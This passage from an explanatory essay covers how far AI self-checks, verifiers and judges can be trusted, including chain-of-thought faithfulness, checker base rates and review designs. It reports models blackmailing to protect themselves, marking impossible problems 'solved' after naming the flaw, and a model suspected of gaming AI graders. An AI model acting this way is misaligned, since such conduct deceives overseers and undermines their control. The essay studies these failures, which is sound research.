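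They then gave the model the question without the hint, together with the first sentence of that trace, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The method resembles activation patching, but it moves text between runs instead of internal states. The share of runs that ended in the hinted answer rose gradually as they included more of the trace, usually without a jump at any single sentence.

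So the hint seems to have biased many small steps, and the text of those steps carried the bias into runs that had no hint. However, the experiment needs one more control, because any trace that ends in B will probably make the model more likely to answer B, even if the trace reached B through an ordinary mistake. Comparing hinted traces with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the effect is specific to the hint.

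Macar and colleagues also found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Reasoning models often write it just before they reconsider a step, so the hint may have made the model less likely to question reasoning that led to the suggested answer. Each sentence in such a trace can look acceptable even when the model went wrong by not reconsidering a step.

The same researchers directly tested whether a stated reason affects what a model does. They delete the sentence that gives the reason and let the model continue. Models often restate a deleted idea later, so the researchers repeat the process until the idea stays out of the whole trace, then compare the outcomes with and without it. In one scenario, models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations"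 were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

Suppose a model rejects the suggested answer 418 and writes that "the addition in step 3 is wrong." An experimenter could delete that remark and every later version of it. If the model still rejected 418 just as often, it didn't need to write the reason down. The faulty addition could still have influenced the verdict through the model's internal states, so the experimenter would also have to change the addition itself to test for that.

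### Working backwards from the suggested answer

A model's internal states can indicate, before it writes any reasoning, that it will adopt a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, probed three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with hints, leaving out reasoning traces that mentioned the hint. Their probe used the model's state just before the trace began, and it predicted which answers would switch to the hinted option about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the whole trace.

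The written argument added little to what an observer could predict without it, at least when the observer was a small model. This doesn't prove that the models had already decided, because they are more likely to switch on questions where they are unsure, and the probe may have detected that uncertainty.

Researchers at Anthropic found a clearer case in 2025 by tracing how parts of the internal state of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another. The problem required the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user suggested an answer of 4 and, according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news account of the experiment, asked the model to double-check it. The model could not calculate this cosine. (In radians it is about 0.755, which makes the product about 3.8.)

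In its working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and then multiplied by 5 to get 4. The tracing showed that the model got 0.8 by combining the user's suggested answer, 4, with the coming multiplication by 5 (4 ÷ 5 = 0.8). The model had used the answer to choose the cosine, although its working derives the answer from the cosine.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the parts of the model's state that represented the 4 and the 5, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the user's suggestion, and the working consistently ended at the new number. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, the model calculated the root and got the right answer whatever the user suggested. So the model's working could reflect a real calculation or only look like one, depending on whether the model could solve the problem.

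This is a single, somewhat artificial example from a model that newer ones have long surpassed, and it shows the model accepting a suggested answer. A model could reject one in a similar way. If a prompt asks it to find the mistake in a correct solution, it can assume there is one and write a step that appears to lead to that conclusion.

### Stating the flaw and answering anyway

A stated reason can also be better than the verdict. The judge in Gozel's experiment accurately described a faulty line of code but then praised it, because the judge had misunderstood the requirement. In Yang and Wang's mechanics problems, models recognised the flaw as a flaw but still reported the problem as solved.

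Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 then answered a corrected version. Eight of the corrections involved a beam whose left end should have lifted off the ground, though a gauge reading put it below its starting position. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside and solved what remained. An engineer might find that reply helpful, but a program that read only the status would not detect the flaw. In five of the 11 cases, the model mentioned the correction only in its prose.

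Older models failed in other ways. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of the 23 cases it failed to reject, but in 5 of those 8 it still gave numbers for the impossible situation. Claude Sonnet 5 often ran the right check and drew the wrong conclusion. In the beam problem, for example, it took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

Yang and Wang later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They ran both versions on four models.

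| Model | Impossible problems rejected: "cannot solve" | Impossible problems rejected: "flawed" with reason | Valid problems solved: "cannot solve" | Valid problems solved: "flawed" with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
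| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The new format probably did more than give the models a better label for flaws they had already found. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, but it rejected every impossible problem with the new format, so the request for a defect may have prompted it to look for one. Opus 4.8 and both Sonnet models also solved fewer valid problems with the new format. The size of the effect is uncertain for Opus 5, which had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 problems in earlier runs with the original format.

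Their companion study, *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (2026), tested whether models miss such flaws because they can't calculate precisely enough. The researchers set the load on a beam, or the speed of a spinning disk, at a known percentage above or below the physical limit, and asked for the limit in separate questions. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 beams loaded beyond collapse, some of them by 10% to 30%. The models' typical error in calculating the limit was at most 0.014%, so imprecision can't explain the misses.

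The three models accepted 74 impossible designs in all. In 27 of those replies, all from the two Opus models among the three, the model wrote that the load or speed exceeded the limit, or gave a limit lower than the load or speed, but still reported the status as "solved". Another 29 replies fitted an altered version of the design, such as one with a stronger beam, and 18 showed no sign of a check. The strongest models in the study, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs and no valid ones.

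When Yang and Wang asked only whether new designs were feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible ones and Gemini rejected all 20 that it received. Neither model rejected a feasible design. The rejected designs included every one that the same model had accepted when it had to give a full answer. Gemini's answers accepting those designs did not mention the limit, so there is no sign that it compared the load with the limit while writing them. Gemini could judge feasibility but apparently did so only when asked.

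Changing how the model reported its answer had less consistent effects. On the original beams, Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 impossible designs under the ordinary rule, 10 when the researchers reworded the rule for declining, and 14 when each requested quantity had its own status. On new designs, separate statuses led it to reject four more beams but fewer disks. Yang and Wang also tested whether the model accepts an impossible design to avoid discarding its other, valid answers. If so, it should reject less often when more valid answers are at stake, but Opus 5's rejections rose from 14 to 18 of 20 when there were three more valid answers.

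### A fault that someone else can check

A specific error is useful to the reader however the model found it. If the stated error is 340 + 68 = 418, the reader can redo the addition in a few seconds. The reader still has to check that the error affects the result. If it does, the colleague's working doesn't support the answer, even if the model found the error only after working out 408. An acceptance is harder to check, because confirming that a solution contains no errors means reviewing all of it.

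*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses this asymmetry to define a passing answer for questions without an answer key. An answer passes if no critic produces a valid objection within a fixed budget. An objection that the answer is incorrect is valid only if it gives evidence of the error that a verifier can confirm. Invented errors like Gemini's then don't count, provided the verifier is good enough to reject them. An answer that passes may still contain an error that stronger critics would have found.

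More specific faults are easier to check automatically. Hu and colleagues had models list each memory operation and its effect in a structured record instead of writing free prose. A program, with occasional help from a language model, then compared the record with the code. In the earlier example, the record would list a particular function as releasing the memory, but the function's code doesn't release it. Hu and colleagues report that their system exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that a model judging free prose had missed.

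A program can also reject verdicts that the model's own reply doesn't support. In the fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a judge rates how each source passage bears on a claim. The program accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge rated at least one passage as favoring that verdict with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise, it changes the verdict to "not enough information". A similar rule could block the status "solved" when a reply gives a collapse load below the stated load. Such rules catch contradictions within a reply, but they miss errors where the judge misreads a passage and gives a verdict that matches the misreading.

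People can misjudge a model's explanation when they check it by reading. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed readers models' moral judgements with step-by-step explanations, some containing errors. Readers' trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had spotted an error in the reasoning. They were also worse at detecting omissions than contradictions or made-up claims. A trace that doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer contains an omission.

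## From a rejected wrong answer to a claim of reliability

The case for relying on a model's checks usually runs like this:

1. In tests, the model rejects wrong answers.
2. So it can tell right answers from wrong ones.
3. So answers that pass its check are more likely to be right.
4. So people can rely on the answers that pass.

Each statement can be true while the next is false. If the test includes no correct candidates, for example, the model may be rejecting wrong ones only because it tends to reject any candidate. If the model accepts a larger share of the correct candidates than of the wrong ones, passing its check makes an answer more likely to be right, as long as the answers in use are like those in the test. Whether people can rely on an answer that passes depends largely on how often the answers were right before the check, which a test of the checker alone doesn't measure.

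### What an accepted answer is worth

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model that writes the answers (the solver) is right 60% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the checker accepts 570 of the 600 correct ones and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. If the solver is right only 10% of the time, the same checker accepts 95 of the 100 correct answers and 270 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 26% of the accepted answers are right.

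In general, let *p* be the solver's accuracy, *a* the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate. Then

P(correct | accepted) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

An acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *a*/*f*, about 3.2 here, whatever the solver's accuracy. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept at most 7.5% of the wrong answers from a solver with 60% accuracy, or about 0.6% of those from a solver with 10% accuracy. This is why self-critique didn't help GPT-4 on the Game of 24 puzzles, where so few of its first attempts were right.

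The value of a rejection also depends on the solver's accuracy, but in the opposite direction.

| Solver's accuracy | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 99% |
| 60% | 83% | 90% |
| 95% | 98% | 42% |

When a solver is right 95% of the time, most of this checker's rejections are mistakes, even though the checker's d′ is a respectable 2.17. Automatically replacing every rejected answer could easily make such a solver less accurate.

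A checker that rejects all 100 wrong candidates in a test could still have a false acceptance rate of about 3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, 22% of the answers it accepted from the 10% solver would be wrong.

### Errors that nobody planted

Test designers often plant errors, for instance by changing 408 to 418, so that they know exactly where each error is. But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. The model that made a real error did not catch it, and a checker with similar training may accept the same step for the same reason.

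Verifiers also tend to miss more of a strong solver's errors, as described earlier. Suppose the checker in the example rejects 70% of the wrong answers in a test but only 17% of the wrong answers a strong solver gives, which was Qwen2.5-72B's rate. If the solver is right 60% of the time, 63% of the accepted answers are right, barely more than the 60% without a check.

The answers can also change in response to the check. Zhou's training on a judge's approval produced more accepted answers but hardly any more right ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something similar in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A false acceptance rate measured before such training is a poor guide to the rate afterward.

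### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues measure a checker by the accuracy it adds:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy.

The checker above has a gain of 23 points with the 60% solver and 16 points with the 10% solver. With the 10% solver, 74% of the accepted answers are still wrong, so a report of the gain should also give the final accuracy.

The measure describes a system in which the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. To test it, Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains correlated with the actual ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three, but a correlation doesn't show that the gains were as large as predicted. Suppose the 60% solver always solves six questions out of ten and never solves the other four. Then 83% of the accepted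 answers are still right if rejected ones are discarded, but retrying doesn't solve any more questions, because every new attempt at the four hard ones is also wrong. Lu and colleagues assume that the solver has some chance of solving each question, but a very small chance causes nearly the same problem.

The study covers 37 models on nine benchmarks, though most comparisons use 21 of them. The gain was largest when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Lu and colleagues attribute this to verifiers' tendency to accept answers that resemble what they would have written. They measured how similar two models' solutions were in content and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Among pairs from different families, the gain also fell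 as similarity rose. Training the Qwen models to reason reduced the gain from checking their own answers and increased the gain from checking those of other families.

Part of this contrast is arithmetic. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking itself, whereas a solver that is right half the time can gain up to 50 from another model's check. A strong verifier's average over other families includes many such solvers. False acceptance rates have no such ceiling, but they show the same contrast. As described earlier, better solvers accepted wrong answers from themselves and their relatives more often, but they accepted those from other families slightly less often. A strong model's errors may also be harder for any verifier to spot, which similarity alone wouldn't explain. And because the gain is measured against the solver rather than the stronger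 of the two models, some of it may be accuracy that the verifier could have achieved by answering alone.

Gains were higher in mathematics, sudoku and logic than in tasks that depend on recalling facts, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it. Gains were also low in matrix multiplication. Multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector exposes most errors with far less arithmetic, although Lu and colleagues say that there is no shortcut for checking. As with casting out nines, a model has to use this method to benefit from it.

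### Two checks that fail together

A second check may catch some of the errors the first one misses. Suppose each check misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 30%. In general, the combined miss rate is 30% times the share of the first check's misses that the second also misses. If that share is 80%, the two together miss 24%.

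If we accept the 60% solver's answers only when they pass both checks, 94% of the accepted answers are right if the checks err independently, and 83% if they err on the same items. Independent checks would also together reject almost 10% of the correct answers, instead of 5%.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often judges repeat each other's errors. The judges graded 5,003 items, each a single criterion applied to a text such as an essay or a chatbot's reply, and human ratings were treated as the correct answers. Three of the judges were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Another, Jev, is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted rating and writes no text, so one might expect it to make different mistakes from the language models.

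The researchers compared Jev's 84 most confident errors on rating scales, 12 from each of seven data sets, with the language models' verdicts on the same items. Of 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong rating, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. That baseline is high because it is based on how often each language model gave the same wrong rating to comparable items, which allows for a general habit of marking strictly. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of verdicts matched, compared with an expected 47.9%.

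Some of these errors may be defensible ratings. Where several people had rated the items, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The confident errors are also an extreme sample. Their excess over independence was 46 percentage points, compared with between 9 and 34 for all of Jev's errors on the rating scales. They still matter most in practice, because a system is least likely to send confident verdicts for a second opinion.

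Combining judges therefore added little accuracy. Keeping Jev's confident verdicts and sending the remaining cases to one of the three language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the confidence cut-off chosen on the test data. This did save money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev. The median rating from a panel of judges never clearly beat the panel's most accurate member. So different vendors and designs are weak evidence that two checks are independent. Testing both on the same wrong answers directly measures how many errors both miss.

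### Whether a rejection changes the answer

A correct rejection does no good if the system submits the rejected answer anyway. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising review, using 4,181 competition mathematics problems and the same model, gpt-oss-120b, in every role. One is a pipeline in which one copy of the model plans, another writes the answer and a third reviews it. The other is a group of three copies that discuss a shared answer and must all approve it before submission.

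| | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that point to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful objections followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repair guided by the reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept after a mistaken objection | 92% | 71% |
| Right on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The pipeline's objections were more often justified, but its solver usually kept the answer. Anyone who measured only the quality of the objections would have picked the less accurate system. A single copy without a reviewer was right on 57.4% of its first submissions. Both designs did far better than that, but used about 8 and 13 times as many tokens.

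Part of the contrast follows from the rules, because the group can't submit an answer while a member objects. The same rules make the group more likely to abandon a correct answer after a mistaken objection.

Yang and colleagues then changed how the pipeline delivered its objections. When the solver had to acknowledge each one, useful objections changed the answer only 17.5% of the time, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. (Final accuracy also counts answers submitted after an evaluator with the reference answer had rejected earlier ones.) Placing the objections directly in the solver's working context raised final accuracy to 86.3%. They read this as tentative support for the idea that uptake matters. But in that version only 22.7% of useful objections changed the answer, a smaller share than in the original pipeline, so greater uptake can't explain the improvement.

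Results from coding agents are more encouraging. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models, on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. In some designs, the software rejected the agent's claim that it had finished and told it to keep working. In others, a separate model, the critic, started fresh with the task and the agent's changes, ran its own tests, and returned its findings for the agent to act on.

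| | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent must continue after claiming to finish | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

In one task, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The critic tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where COBOL's format has none. The agent reproduced the failure, fixed it and passed the benchmark's grader. An objection that includes a failing case is hard to dismiss, because the agent can run the case itself.

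The averages hide large differences between models. In the critic design with the highest average on SWE-bench, two of the seven models account for two-thirds of the gain. The results also only partly support Lu and colleagues' advice to choose a verifier from another family. The critic was a Qwen model, and agents from other families gained the most from it on SWE-bench, but the two Qwen agents had the largest average gains on Terminal-Bench. Whether the critic and agent share a family may matter less when the critic runs tests than when it only gives an opinion.

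### Checks outside the model

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Neither depends on a model's judgement, so a confident tone or persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result.

A sound proof checker also avoids the base-rate problem. Its false acceptance rate is zero, so every proof it accepts is valid, even if the solver succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. Unit tests are weaker because they cover only some inputs. If the solver writes a correct program 10% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of faulty ones, then 69% of the programs that pass are correct.

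The last step is to confirm that the check covers what people wanted. In two of Zhang and colleagues' cases, agents ran checks that gave correct results but tested the wrong requirement. One agent had to repair a document's layout without making forbidden word changes. It confirmed that the document compiled but overlooked invalid substitutions. Another had to speed up a database query. It confirmed that the output was unchanged but missed the limit on running time.

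Formal proofs carry the same risk, because the theorem can be misstated. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is easy to prove but worthless. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question, though the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. If a model writes the tests or the formal statement and nobody reads them, the result still depends on the model's judgement.

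### Work without an answer key

No program can test whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, so the best available answer key is the opinion of experts, who often disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test from such opinions in *TASTE*. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model passes an item if it prefers the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

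The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. For this estimate, they took a score for each proposal from a researcher who had not discussed it with the person behind the label, then compared the two scores. The more usual method, which requires one other person to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

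Even 60% is weak evidence that the best model can judge proposals. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had arbitrary preferences, the best would agree with about 60% of the labels on average. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that it can judge them.

The models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same one.

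The labels have limits too. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *TASTE*, worked out that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. A model that matched such labels perfectly would be predicting quick expert opinions, and the proposals might still fail when carried out. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from machine-learning papers and labelled with peer reviewers' soundness scores. Those scores come from reviews of the finished papers, so they also record expert opinion rather than whether an idea worked.

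### What a reliability claim should report

A checker's error rates apply to a particular solver and kind of question, so a careful claim names the checker, the solver and the kind of question. To give an example with invented figures, a solver answered 1,000 questions from a company's help desk and got 600 right. The checker judged the solver's own answers rather than planted errors, and accepted 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it accepted, 83% were right, and 31% of the questions had no accepted answer. A second checker rejected only 24 of the 120 wrong answers that the first had accepted.

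If the system revises rejected answers, the claim should also include the accuracy of the final answers, how often revision made a correct answer wrong, and how accurate the stronger model was alone at the same cost. Each rate should be given with the number of cases it is based on, especially a false acceptance rate close to zero. The report should identify who or what decided which answers were right and, if it was a panel of experts, how often they agreed.

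The questions should come from the intended use, because high test scores may not predict how well a model performs there. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two that lead the institute's index of benchmark results, met its standard for employees. Developers also have to measure the rates again if they replace the solver or train it on the checker's verdicts.
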